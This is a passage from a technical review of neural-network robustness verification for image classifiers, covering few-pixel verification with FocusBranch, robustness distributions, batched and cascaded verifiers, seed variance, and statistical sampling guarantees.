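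A candidate instance pairs an image with a budget for which nobody has yet found an adversarial example. Deng and colleagues first ran the σ-zero attack on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images. They then excluded every image for which σ-zero, an earlier FocusBranch run or another verifier had found an adversarial example within the budget.

The 87.2% is therefore the share of candidates verified, not the share of images that are robust. The fully connected networks classified 598 of their 600 test images correctly. FocusBranch proved 367 of them (61%) robust to five-pixel changes and timed out on another 54, so at most 421 (70%) are robust. A better attack could also raise the 87.2% without any improvement to the verifier, because it would remove vulnerable images from the candidates.

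The choice of networks also helped, because five of the six fully connected networks were trained to resist few-pixel changes, which generally makes verification easier. On the sixth, FocusBranch verified 47 of 68 candidates (69%) at five pixels, while the improved CoVerD verified nine.

Part of the advantage comes from processing many nodes in parallel on the GPUs. Deng and colleagues repeated the harder tests on one GPU without parallel processing. FocusBranch still verified more cases on fully connected networks, 292 against 197, but fewer on convolutional ones, 140 against 155, so its lead on convolutional networks comes mainly from parallel processing. Small differences are unreliable because timing noise affected the plans of both programs. When Deng and colleagues repeated one test, FocusBranch went from 15 verified images to 18 and the improved CoVerD went from 18 to 12. A later version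 of FocusBranch smooths its estimates to prevent this.

As of late 2026, exact verification can settle nearly all cases with three or four changed pixels on small networks, but only somewhat more than half of those with six, which is less than 1% of the pixels in an MNIST image. On the largest network tested, which has 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch verified eight of nine candidates with up to three changed pixels. On CIFAR-10, it verified four of five candidates.

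### From yes-or-no answers to bounds for a test set

A single FocusBranch run either times out or determines whether an adversarial example exists within its pixel budget. Running it with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on makes it an anytime method for bounding the smallest adversarial distance a(x). The lower bound starts at 1, and an attack provides the first upper bound.

| Result at budget t | Effect on the bounds for a(x) |
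|---|---|
| Verified | The lower bound rises to t + 1 |
| Adversarial example, after t − 1 was verified | Both bounds become t |
| Time-out | Both bounds stay the same |

Suppose an attack changes the network's label for an image by altering eight pixels, and FocusBranch verifies budgets of up to five pixels but times out at six. The distance is then 6, 7 or 8. With more time, FocusBranch might verify six pixels, which would leave 7 or 8, or find an adversarial example, which would make the distance exactly 6. The time-out is not evidence for either result. A test-set average should still include the image with its interval of 6 to 8, because images that time out may be more or less robust than the rest.

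Small budgets are also much faster to verify. On a fully connected network with 512 neurons, successful verifications took 0.3 seconds on average at three pixels and 54 seconds at six. It therefore makes sense to try each budget on all unfinished images before moving to the next budget, so that one difficult image does not delay the others.

The counts that Deng and colleagues report for this network give bounds for its 100 test images, all of which it classified correctly:

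| Pixel budget | Proved robust | Time-outs | Known to be vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 70 | 2 | 28 |
| 5 | 52 | 5 | 43 |
| 6 | 29 | 17 | 54 |

The median distance is exactly 6 despite the time-outs, because at least 52 images have a distance above 5 and at least 54 have a distance of at most 6. The 25% quantile is exactly 4, because only ten images have a distance of at most 3 and at least 28 have a distance of at most 4.

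The mean is less certain. If every distance above 7 counts as 7, the mean is the sum of the shares of images with distances above 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 6. All 100 images have distances above 0, and between 90 and 100 have distances above 1 and above 2. The counts in the table put this capped mean between 5.21 and 5.65 pixels.

The lower bound of 5.21 also holds for the ordinary mean, but the upper bound does not. The upper bound on the mean depends on how many pixels an attack must change in the 46 images with no known adversarial example within six pixels. If no attack succeeded on any of them, each would count as 784 pixels, as with the railway images, and the bound would rise to about 363.

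## Robustness distributions: measuring every input in the test set

Repeated verifier queries at different perturbation sizes can measure the largest L∞ change that an image withstands, much like repeated FocusBranch runs with growing pixel budgets. Bosman and colleagues do this for every image in a sample and report the whole distribution of results instead of one number. They call an image's L∞ safe radius its critical ε. Bastani and colleagues plotted the same distribution as the curve φ, but they had only estimates, while Bosman and colleagues use proofs.

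### Three objections to robust accuracy

Most verification studies fix one perturbation size ε and report the robust accuracy at that size. Bosman and colleagues raise three objections:

- Someone has to choose ε in advance, without necessarily knowing which size is acceptable.
- The result does not show how large a change any individual input withstands.
- Two networks with similar robust accuracy can still differ widely. Many inputs of one network may withstand changes only slightly larger than ε, while those of the other withstand much larger ones.

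The ranking of two of their MNIST networks depends on ε. At 0.012, a common size in earlier work, the network net had a robust accuracy of 100% on training images and relu_4_1024 had 93%. At 0.04, net had 49% and relu_4_1024 had 66%, so testing only at 0.012 would have favoured the network that is weaker against larger changes.

### Searching several sizes at once

The answer for one perturbation size also settles the answer for some others. If no change of up to 0.08 alters the label, no change of up to 0.04 does either, and an adversarial example within 0.09 is also within 0.10. Ordinary binary search therefore tests the middle of the remaining range and discards half each time. But nobody can predict how long a query will take, and one slow query delays the whole search.

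In k-binary search, k queries run at the same time and divide the remaining range into k + 1 roughly equal parts. In this invented example, the safe radius is 0.085, the grid has 11 sizes from 0.01 to 0.11, and k is 2:

| Round | Sizes tested | First answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 and 0.08 | No adversarial example within 0.08 | 0.04 is safe too, so its query stops |
| 2 | 0.09 and 0.10 | Adversarial example within 0.09 | 0.10 is unsafe too, so its query stops |

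The safe radius therefore lies between 0.08 and 0.09. The search started four queries but had to finish only two. Ordinary binary search would have needed three or four in sequence. The first answer does not always make the other query unnecessary. If the proof for 0.04 had arrived first, the query at 0.08 would have continued, and the free processor would have started on another size in the remaining range.

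Bosman and colleagues used a grid of 200 sizes from 0.001 to 0.399. They compared five values of k on 1,147 pairs of a network and a training image, and all five gave the same radii. The averages per pair were:

| k | Queries | Queries that ran out of memory | Elapsed hours | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
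| 8 | 28.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Running eight queries in parallel gave the fastest results but used the most processor time. Bosman and colleagues chose k = 2 because it needed the fewest queries. Its advantage over ordinary binary search (k = 1) may come from memory failures at k = 1, which hardly occurred at other values of k. Without those failures, k = 1 would have needed about 7.8 queries.

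### Intervals instead of exact values

If the verifier proves that 0.003 is safe and finds an adversarial example within 0.005, the next size on the grid, the safe radius could be anywhere between 0.003 and 0.005. If the queries at 0.005 and 0.007 run out of time or memory and the smallest known adversarial example is within 0.009, the safe radius could be anywhere between 0.003 and 0.009. Bosman and colleagues record the lower end, 0.003, in both cases. They call the width of this interval the verification gap.

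The search is an anytime method, and at any moment the lower and upper ends of the intervals form two distributions that enclose the true distribution. On the 12 MNIST networks in the main experiment, failed queries widened only 61 of 2,301 intervals (2.7%). For the rest, the search located the radius to within one grid step (0.002).

### Twelve MNIST networks

The 12 networks are fully connected ReLU networks that verification researchers often use, with test accuracies from 75.7% to 99.6%. None had adversarial training. Bosman and colleagues took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, and left out those that a network misclassified. Their verifier used branch and bound, which splits a problem into parts and keeps splitting only those that its bounds do not settle. Each query had a one-hour limit, and the measurements with k = 2 took about 8,100 processor hours in total.

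The earlier log-normal result comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves. Values are log-normal if their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The test rejected a log-normal distribution for only one of the 12 networks, net_256x4.

The test found no significant difference between training and test images for any network. Bosman and colleagues conclude that the training images are enough to analyse a network's overall robustness. But with about 100 images per group, the test usually misses differences of less than 19 percentage points. The mean radius was lower on the test images for ten networks and equal for the other two, so a small difference may exist. All networks were evaluated on the same test images, so the lower means could also be due to those images being slightly harder.

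The weak images differ from network to network. The rank correlation between the radii of two networks, which is 1 if the images rank in the same order for both, averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. One network's most vulnerable images are therefore a poor predictor of another's.

### The lower tail

The weakest inputs matter most for security, but the log-normal result provides little evidence about them, because a test can fail to reject a distribution that is wrong. With 100 images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects a given curve at the usual 5% level only if it differs from the data by more than about 14 percentage points somewhere. Suppose a log-normal curve puts 5% of images below a radius of 0.02, but the true share is 15%. The test would usually miss this ten-point difference, even though three times as many images are vulnerable as the curve predicts. Fitting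 the curve to the same images makes rejection even rarer, unless the test's threshold is adjusted for the fitting.

The log-normal distribution fits the lower tail poorly for net_256x6, one of the 11 networks that passed. The network's radii on the training images had a mean of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.035. In a log-normal distribution with these values, fewer than one image in a billion would have a radius below 0.003. Yet the smallest recorded radius was 0.001 in both the 97 training images and the 98 test images. Unless queries failed at the next grid sizes, the images with this recorded radius had true radii below 0.003.

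Bosman and colleagues also measured 400 more training images for five networks, and the radii no longer passed the log-normal test. They attribute this to the test, which they consider overly conservative for large samples, especially when the values lie on a grid. Rounding the radii to a grid may contribute, but a larger sample also makes the test more sensitive. With 400 images, a difference of about seven points is enough to reject the log-normal fit. The log-normal curve is therefore best treated as an approximation to the bulk of the distribution.

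### Adversarial training and harder datasets

Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images. Bosman and colleagues applied it to their fully connected networks using two attacks, FGSM and PGD. FGSM computes each attack in a single gradient step, while PGD takes several smaller steps. For relu_4_1024, the mean recorded radius rose from about 0.07 to 0.22 with FGSM and 0.29 with PGD. However, PGD reduced test accuracy from 94% to 78%, and the mean covers only correctly classified images.

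Adversarial training also changed the shape of the distributions. Two MNIST networks were retrained with each method, and the radii on test images failed the log-normal test for all four resulting networks. For one network trained on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs, the radii instead failed the test after standard training and passed it after both forms of adversarial training.

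More robust networks were generally harder to verify. For the MNIST network nn, the number of time-outs rose from 3 to 209 with FGSM and 178 with PGD. For GTSRB and CIFAR-10, Bosman and colleagues switched to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors and won the annual competition for such tools from 2021 to 2023. Even so, many intervals remained wide. Adding the average verification gap to the mean of the lower ends gives these bounds on the mean distance for two GTSRB networks:

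| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Lower bound on the mean | Upper bound on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers | Standard | 80.0% | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Six layers | FGSM | 60.4% | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| Six layers | PGD | 61.3% | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Seven layers | Standard | 79.4% | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Seven layers | FGSM | 58.6% | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| Seven layers | PGD | 67.3% | 0.015 | 0.044 |

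For the six-layer network, the lower bounds after both forms of adversarial training exceed the old upper bound of 0.013, so both forms raised the mean over correctly classified images. For the seven-layer network, the lower bounds also rose, but the old and new intervals overlap, so the bounds alone do not prove that the network became more robust.

The results for CIFAR-10 were worse. On the fully connected network, the verifier could not resolve any query for 30% of the correctly classified test images after standard training, 51% after FGSM training and 62% after PGD training. Bosman and colleagues excluded this network from further analysis, along with the convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, whose lower bounds were often zero. Their method therefore gives reliable distributions for small MNIST networks, but not yet for most networks on harder datasets.

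### One number from the distribution

Ranking networks by their full robustness distributions is awkward. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose representing each distribution by a low quantile. This robustness margin is the perturbation size that all but a fraction σ of correctly classified inputs withstand. With σ = 0.05, it is the 5% quantile of the critical ε values. They argue that σ is easier to choose than ε because engineers already work with acceptable error rates. But a user still has to judge whether the resulting perturbation size is large enough, and the margin does not show how vulnerable the weakest 5% of those inputs are.

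In tests by Bosman and colleagues, the networks' ranking depended on the summary used. At σ = 0.05, net and relu_4_1024 were equally robust, and both were more robust than net_256x4. But on the training images they measured, net_256x4 had a much larger mean radius than net (0.072 against 0.042). A typical image is harder to attack on net_256x4 than on net, but net_256x4 has more images that are very easy to attack.

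Kielhöfer and colleagues also tested how many images such a comparison needs. They computed the critical ε for about 1,000 images on each of the three networks and repeatedly drew samples of 10 to 850 values. They needed at least 200 images to identify the more robust network reliably without assuming anything about the distribution, and about 100 if they assumed it was log-normal. Both methods give confidence intervals and usually result in a tie when there are too few images.

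The saving depends on the log-normal curve being accurate in the lower tail, where the evidence for it is weakest. The log-normal estimates were compatible with the reference value for all three networks, including net_256x4, which had failed the log-normal test. But this check was easy to pass, because the reference value only had to lie within the combined spread of 1,000 intervals. The log-normal assumption is harder to justify for adversarially trained MNIST networks, most of which failed the test.

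### Verifying similar images together

Verifying a test set is slow largely because a verifier usually starts from scratch on each image. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) introduced BaVerLy, a sound and complete verifier that checks small groups of similar images together at a fixed L∞ perturbation size.

BaVerLy groups images of the same class that switch on nearly the same ReLU units. It then proceeds in three steps:

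1. For each image separately, it computes the range of values that each unit can take, up to a chosen middle layer.
2. From that layer on, it analyses the whole group as one optimisation problem. A binary variable for each image selects that image's ranges. If no selection leads to a wrong label, all the images are robust.
3. If some selection does lead to a wrong label, its binary variable identifies the suspect image. BaVerLy verifies that image alone, removes it from the group and continues with the others.

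The suspect image may still be robust, because the ranges at the middle layer include combinations of values that no permitted image produces. Keeping the images' ranges separate is essential. When Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen instead merged the images into one large box at the input, the program proved at most two images robust in ten hours. BaVerLy settled all 98 correctly classified images in the same set in 1.4 hours.

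BaVerLy also adjusts the group size as it runs, favouring sizes at which it has proved many images robust per unit of time. On 20 sets of 100 images each, drawn from MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was on average 2.3 times faster than MIPVerify, which checks images one by one. The largest speedup was 4.1 times, from 23.6 hours to 5.8 hours. On sets of 100 images from mixed classes, where fewer images resemble each other, it was 1.4 to 2.6 times faster. Because BaVerLy builds on MIPVerify, these comparisons isolate the benefit of grouping, but they do not show that BaVerLy is faster than α,β-CROWN.

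Each BaVerLy run gives one point on the curve of a robustness distribution. On one convolutional MNIST network with ε = 0.1, 69 of 88 correctly classified images were robust, while a faster incomplete verifier could prove only 56 robust. Runs at several other values of ε would trace the rest of the curve. Each run would need to include only the images whose robustness at that ε was not already settled by earlier runs, although Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen did not test this.

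### Cascades of verifiers

Incomplete verifiers can also narrow the interval that contains robust accuracy. The lower bound is the share of inputs that they certify, and the upper bound is the share on which an attack fails. *Cascading Robustness Verification* raises the lower bound by applying several verifiers in order, from least to most computation. Since every verifier is sound, a proof from any one of them is enough to certify an input, and only uncertified inputs go on to the next.

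The experiments used ε = 0.1 and two MNIST networks with 500 hidden units each. Grad-NN was trained to limit its gradients, and LP-NN was trained with a method designed for linear-programming bounds. The first verifier uses linear programming. The second uses semidefinite programming, which gives tighter bounds but takes about 329 minutes per input.

| | Grad-NN | LP-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by the first verifier | 42% | 82% |
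| Certified by the cascade | 88% | 88% |
| Upper bound from the PGD attack | 90% | 88% |
| Minutes per input, cascade | 191 | 59 |

Grad-NN's robust accuracy is therefore between 88% and 90%, and LP-NN's is exactly 88%. With the first verifier alone, LP-NN would have looked almost twice as robust as Grad-NN, mainly because its training suited that verifier.

On these networks, the second verifier alone also certified 88%, so the cascade saved time but did not improve the bound. A cascade can save time and improve the bound when the slower verifier fails to finish on some inputs. In another MNIST test, the two verifiers certified 14% and 22% separately but 36% together, which narrowed the interval from 22–48% to 36–48%.

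A stepwise version adds the second verifier's constraints gradually and skips those that contribute little. The paper reports that this cuts the time for LP-NN to 35 minutes, almost 90% less than the second verifier alone. However, every cascade time in the main comparison equals the share of inputs that the first verifier left uncertified multiplied by the next stage's average time. These times are therefore too low if the remaining inputs take longer than average, and those inputs may well be harder. For Grad-NN, a simplified second verifier also certified 88% in 152 minutes, while the fastest stepwise version without the first verifier took 192, so trying several sets of constraints was unnecessary there.

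### Differences between training seeds

All these measurements describe one trained network. Retraining the same design with another seed, the number that sets the random starting values, can give a very different result. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten copies of a small network on MNIST with different seeds and stopped each at a test accuracy of at least 99.4%. They did the same with images of the Martian surface with or without frost, using a threshold of 84%. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, allowing five minutes per image.

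| Dataset | ε | Mean certified share | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracies of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but their certified shares differed by up to 83 points. Part of this spread may come from the verifier, because a time-out counts against a network even if the network is robust at that input.

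The fixed ε also magnifies the differences. The mean certified share on MNIST falls by about 30 points when ε rises by 0.001, so a standard deviation of this size could arise if the networks' typical radii varied by roughly 0.001, about a seventh of 0.007. A robustness distribution for each seed would show whether the curves are only shifted by about that much or differ in shape.

Le and Cao compared these figures with 11 papers on certified robustness, which reported improvements of 2.0 to 9.9 points without confidence intervals. All of these improvements are smaller than the largest standard deviation on either dataset, which is a good reason to train several copies of a network before crediting an improvement to a new method. The 11 improvements may still be real, since Le and Cao used ordinary training, and networks trained for certification may vary less.

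They also split the 100 images into halves to test whether a seed that does well on one set of images does well on another. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.97 for MNIST but as low as 0.31 for the Mars images. With only 50 images per half, chance can add an error of up to about seven points to each share, as much as the usual difference between seeds on the Mars images. The weak correlation may therefore be due to the small samples, and more images would be needed to tell whether some seeds are reliably better.

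## From a test set to the population: guarantees by sampling

A robustness figure for a test set can differ from the population's true figure for two reasons. The program may have found bounds rather than exact distances for some images, and the images are only a sample of the inputs that the network could receive. More computing narrows the bounds, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* did for robust accuracy, but reducing the sampling error requires more images.

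FocusBranch's results for six-pixel changes contain errors from both time-outs and sampling. It proved 29 of 100 test images robust and timed out on 17, so between 29% and 46% of the test set is robust. If the images were independent draws from a larger population, the exact binomial interval would put the population's robust share between 20% and 56% at a 95% confidence level. Even if all 17 time-outs were resolved, the interval would still be about 20 percentage points wide.

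### When every sampled input passes

Suppose a researcher draws n inputs independently from the population and runs a sound verifier on each at a fixed perturbation size. If a share p of the population is non-robust, each draw passes with a probability of at most 1 − p, and all n pass with a probability of at most

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1% and n = 459, this is just under 1%. If all 459 inputs pass, the researcher can therefore state at a 99% confidence level that at most 1% of the population is non-robust. For a permitted chance of error α, the required number of inputs is

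n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

| Largest non-robust share | Inputs for 95% confidence | Inputs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The size of the network and the number of pixels do not appear in the formula, although they affect how long each check takes.

The 99% describes how reliable the test is. A network with a non-robust share above 1% has at most a 1% chance of passing. The 99% is not the probability that a particular network meets the 1% limit, because that also depends on how common such networks are.

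A time-out has to count as a failure, and a single failure among the 459 inputs invalidates the claim. A researcher who decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs 662 inputs.

### The minimum, the quantiles and the mean

The same formula describes how the minimum over a test set tends to fall as the set grows, even though the network stays the same. Suppose changing one or two pixels can alter the label of 1% of the images in the population. A sample of 10 images then has a 10% chance of including such an image, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance, and a sample of 1,000 has a chance of more than 99.99%.

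The sample minimum can still bound a low quantile of the population. With 99% confidence, the smallest distance among 459 images is at most the population's 1% quantile.

Other quantiles need two of the ordered distances a₍₁₎ ≤ a₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ a₍ₙ₎. Let B be the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The interval from a₍ⱼ₎ to a₍ₖ₎ contains the quantile q(p) with a probability of at least

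Pr[ j ≤ B ≤ k − 1 ].

This works because each draw falls at or below q(p) with probability p, so the number of sampled distances at or below q(p) has the same distribution as B. If several inputs can share a distance, the interval is at least this reliable. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distance distribution, unlike the log-normal curves of Bosman and colleagues. With 100 images, the interval from the smallest to the tenth-smallest distance contains the 5% quantile with 96.6% confidence. With 1,000 images, the interval from the 36th-smallest to the 65th-smallest distance is enough for 95% confidence.

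If a program has computed only bounds on the distances, the j-th smallest lower bound and the k-th smallest upper bound can replace a₍ⱼ₎ and a₍ₖ₎, because raising a distance never lowers a quantile. For the FocusBranch network above, the 25% quantile of the test set was exactly 4 pixels. The 17th-smallest lower bound is 4 and the 35th-smallest upper bound is 5, so the population's 25% quantile is 4 or 5 at a confidence level of at least 95%. The time-outs make no difference to this range, so the uncertainty comes entirely from the sample.

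The mean is harder to guarantee, because a few very robust inputs can raise it a lot. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of n independent values from a range of width w:

Pr[ |sample mean − true mean| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/w²).

For the 5,300 small MNIST images in the DeepTRE experiment, a distance can range from 1 to 196 pixels. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is 3.6 pixels, more than the estimated mean of 2.1. Capping distances at 7 reduces the margin to 0.11 pixels, which is another reason to report a capped mean.

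### Dependent draws and repeated looks

All these formulas require independent draws. Suppose 459 video frames come from 46 clips, each with about ten nearly identical frames that are either all robust or all non-robust. The sample then contains only 46 independent draws. If 1% of clips are non-robust, the probability that all the frames pass is 0.99⁴⁶, or 63%, compared with just under 1% for 459 independent draws.

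Looking at the results before deciding when to stop also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a researcher plans to test 459 inputs, finds one failure, and continues to 662 because one failure is allowed at that size. A network with a non-robust share of exactly 1% now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 1% to 1.6%.

Choosing the best of several networks causes the same problem. If a developer tests 20 networks that are all slightly too weak, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 20%. Dividing the permitted chance of error by 20 fixes this, but increases the sample from 459 to 757 inputs. If the developer retrains a network on the inputs that failed, the retrained network needs a new sample, because the old sample is no longer independent of it.

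### Probably approximately global robustness

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, obtain many claims from a single sample without this problem. Their claims concern a data distribution and depend on the network's prediction confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the predicted label. For a distance ρ and a prediction confidence κ, the network is approximately globally robust if

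Pr[ a(X) < ρ | conf(X) ≥ κ ] < ε.

Here X is a random input and ε is a share of inputs, not a perturbation size. "Approximately" refers to this permitted share, and "probably" allows for the chance that the sample is misleading.

Each sampled input becomes a point with two coordinates, its distance and its prediction confidence. The counterexamples to a claim lie in one corner of the plane, where the distance is below ρ and the confidence is at least κ. An ε-net is a set of points that has at least one point in every such corner whose probability is at least ε. So if the sample is an ε-net and a corner contains no sampled point, that corner's probability is below ε.

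This bounds the share of all inputs that are both confident and weak. To bound the share of weak inputs among confident ones, Blohm and colleagues divide by the share of inputs with a prediction confidence of at least κ. They use the ordered confidence values to find the highest κ that at least a share p_min of the population reaches, and make no claim for higher values of κ. The final bound is ε/p_min.

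A random sample of size s is an ε-net, and the confidence bound holds too, with a probability of at least 1 − α if

s ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) · ( ln(2/α) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8)) ).

Since s appears on both sides, a program has to solve for it numerically. The factor 2 before ln(2s) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the corners, which is the size of the largest set of points from which the corners can pick out every subset. It stays at 2 regardless of the number of pixels or classes, because the method uses only two numbers per input.

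Blohm and colleagues used two settings, both with α = 1%. The last row applies the simple formula to one pair of ρ and κ fixed in advance, with the same half of α reserved for the confidence bound:

| | Local check by attack | Local check by verifier |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| p_min | 1% | 5% |
| Bound on the weak share, ε/p_min | 1% | 5% |
| Sampled inputs | 989,534 | 31,635 |
| Inputs for one claim fixed in advance | 52,981 | 2,117 |

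Choosing ρ and κ freely after seeing the data therefore requires 15 to 19 times as many inputs. A user who needs only 100 pairs and lists them beforehand could divide the error among them and would need only about 99,000 inputs in the first setting.

The prediction confidence keeps the original worst-case definition from failing at every decision boundary, and a user can also use it to look up a distance for a new input. The lookup function M(κ) returns the smallest distance among sampled inputs with a prediction confidence of at least κ. For example, if the sampled inputs with at least 90% confidence have distances of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.08, M(0.9) is 0.03.

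However, the bound for κ = 0.9 covers all inputs at 90% or above, and those at exactly 90% may be the least robust. Blohm and colleagues therefore give a separate bound for a new input. The probability that the input's distance is below the value looked up for it is less than ε times the number of steps in M. With ε = 0.01% and 60 steps, the most in their main results, this bound is 0.6%.

### How well the guarantees carried over

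Blohm and colleagues made 230 runs on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters. They built M from one set of images and checked both bounds on 10,000 test images. Both bounds held in 211 runs, and the excess was small in the other 19. At most 44 test images fell below their looked-up distances in any run.

Some of these violations may be due to chance. The largest share of weak inputs was 1.7%, where the guarantee allowed 1%. Only about 130 of the 10,000 test images reach the highest prediction confidence that the guarantee covers, so two weak images among them are enough to exceed 1%.

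Blohm and colleagues attribute most violations to unrepresentative samples. Five of the six violations for a small MNIST network came from a single split of the data, and they saw a similar pattern for one CIFAR-10 network. Without these two groups, 5 of 180 runs (2.8%) violated a bound, more than the permitted 1%. But they chose which groups to exclude after seeing the results, so the 2.8% is probably too low.

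MNIST has only 60,000 training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so Blohm and colleagues drew validation images repeatedly and added Gaussian noise. The draws are independent, but they come from a distribution of noisy copies, so strictly the guarantee covers that distribution and not the population of images.

Their theorem on distribution shift extends the guarantee to real images if the two distributions are close enough. Let Λ be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The bound then rises from ε/p_min to

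(ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ).

This tolerates very little shift. In the first setting, a Λ of 0.1% raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and a Λ of 0.5% raises it above 100%, which makes it uninformative. Noisy copies of a few thousand photographs could easily differ from new photographs by more than that. The evidence that the bounds carry over to real images therefore comes from the test results, not the theorem. The simple guarantee for all inputs is less fragile, because a shift of Λ adds at most Λ to the non-robust share.

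### When the local check is an attack

With a verifier, each measured distance is a lower bound on the true distance, so the guarantee covers true robustness. Most of the runs used PGD, which gives only upper bounds. The mathematics still holds, but the guarantee is then only that PGD finds an adversarial example within ρ for few inputs, and other inputs may have one that PGD misses.

These can differ widely. In the LeNet tests of Bastani and colleagues, the measured non-robust share was 0.01% with a one-step attack and 7.15% with the linear program. If these shares held for the population, a sample of 459 images would pass the one-step attack with a probability of 95.5%, and a researcher would then report a non-robust share of at most 1% when the true share is at least 7.15%.

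PGD is much stronger than that attack, but a larger sample does not reveal the adversarial examples PGD misses. The test results of Blohm and colleagues do not reveal them either, because the same local check was used on the test images and the sample. PGD makes the method practical for large networks, since the verifier took about four hours on their 1.7-million-parameter MNIST network for a sample one-thirtieth the size.

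### Random instead of worst-case perturbations

The methods so far draw inputs at random but search for the worst perturbation of each. Other methods also draw the perturbations at random. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case definitions are too strict for networks that face no attacker, because an unlikely failure may be acceptable. They require only that, for most pairs of nearby inputs from the data distribution, the outputs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs.

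*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* by Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) measures the probability that a random perturbation changes the label. Because this probability may be tiny, the paper estimates it in stages. To estimate a probability of one in a million, the program could use six stages. Each stage would keep the tenth of the samples closest to a label change, then copy and vary them before the next stage. If no perturbation changes the label, the search would never end, so it stops once the estimate falls below a chosen probability and returns zero, which is a statistical estimate and does not prove that no such perturbation exists.

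The worst-case and random measures can rank networks differently. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) compares two classifiers around the same input. The first has its nearest adversarial example farther from the input than the second does, but it mislabels most points within the chosen radius, while the second mislabels far fewer. The second is better for randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most frequent label.

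Random perturbations find few adversarial examples because many small changes have to add up rather than cancel. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to r, the classifier's margin falls by the sum of the changes, and a drop of 307r changes the label. An attacker can cause this drop by raising every number by r/10, a tenth of the permitted change. If the changes are instead independent and uniform between -r and r, they mostly cancel, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of such a drop is less than one in two million. The random score is therefore above 99.9999%.

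Trained networks show the same gap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, tested a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, drawing 100 random perturbations per image. The random scores cover correctly classified images only:

| Training | Labels kept under random changes | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| With uniform random noise | 99.12% | 0.0% |
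| Adversarial, with PGD | 99.63% | 46.34% |

Training with random noise removed more than half of the random failures but gave no protection against AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks. The random score also depends on the type of noise. For the standard network and changes of up to 0.12, the score was 47% with uniform noise and 30% with Laplace noise.

### gRoMA's scores for CIFAR-10

gRoMA, the tool of Levy and colleagues, scores each class separately. Formally, the score is the probability that a random change of at most a given L∞ size, applied to a random image of the class, changes the network's score for that class by less than a set amount.

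gRoMA uses a local method from Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, which works as follows:

1. It draws random perturbations of one image, usually 1,000.
2. For each, it records the highest score of any wrong label.
3. It fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates how often they would exceed a threshold.

In one example with a threshold of 60%, the wrong-label scores averaged 50%, and the fitted curve gave a robustness of 95.9%. gRoMA averages such robustness values over the correctly classified images of a class. gRoMA defines robustness by changes in the correct label's score, but RoMA uses the scores of wrong labels, so the computed value may differ from the defined one.

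Levy and colleagues tested a DenseNet, which had 93.7% accuracy, on 100 images per class. They allowed perturbations of up to 0.04 and set the threshold to 0.07. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, and testing each class took less than 21 minutes.

Levy and colleagues report significant gaps between classes, but the whole range is 0.39 points and their margin of error is 5 points. The airplane images also showed only one aircraft model, the Airbus A320. Levy and colleagues expected this to raise the score, and it means the result does not describe airplanes in general.

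Even the 5-point margin depends on an assumption about the scores. Levy and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to put the chance of a larger error below 0.16% for every class. But they assume that the local scores lie within five standard deviations of the mean, which they justify with a normal distribution. The scores are only certain to lie between 0 and 1, and with that range and 100 images, the inequality gives no useful limit on the chance of a 5-point error. A 99% guarantee for that margin would need 1,060 images per class.

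The local scores are unlikely to be normally distributed. In the earlier RoMA experiment, the scores for trucks had a mean of 99.39% and a standard deviation of 4.26 points. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would put 44% of the scores above 100%.

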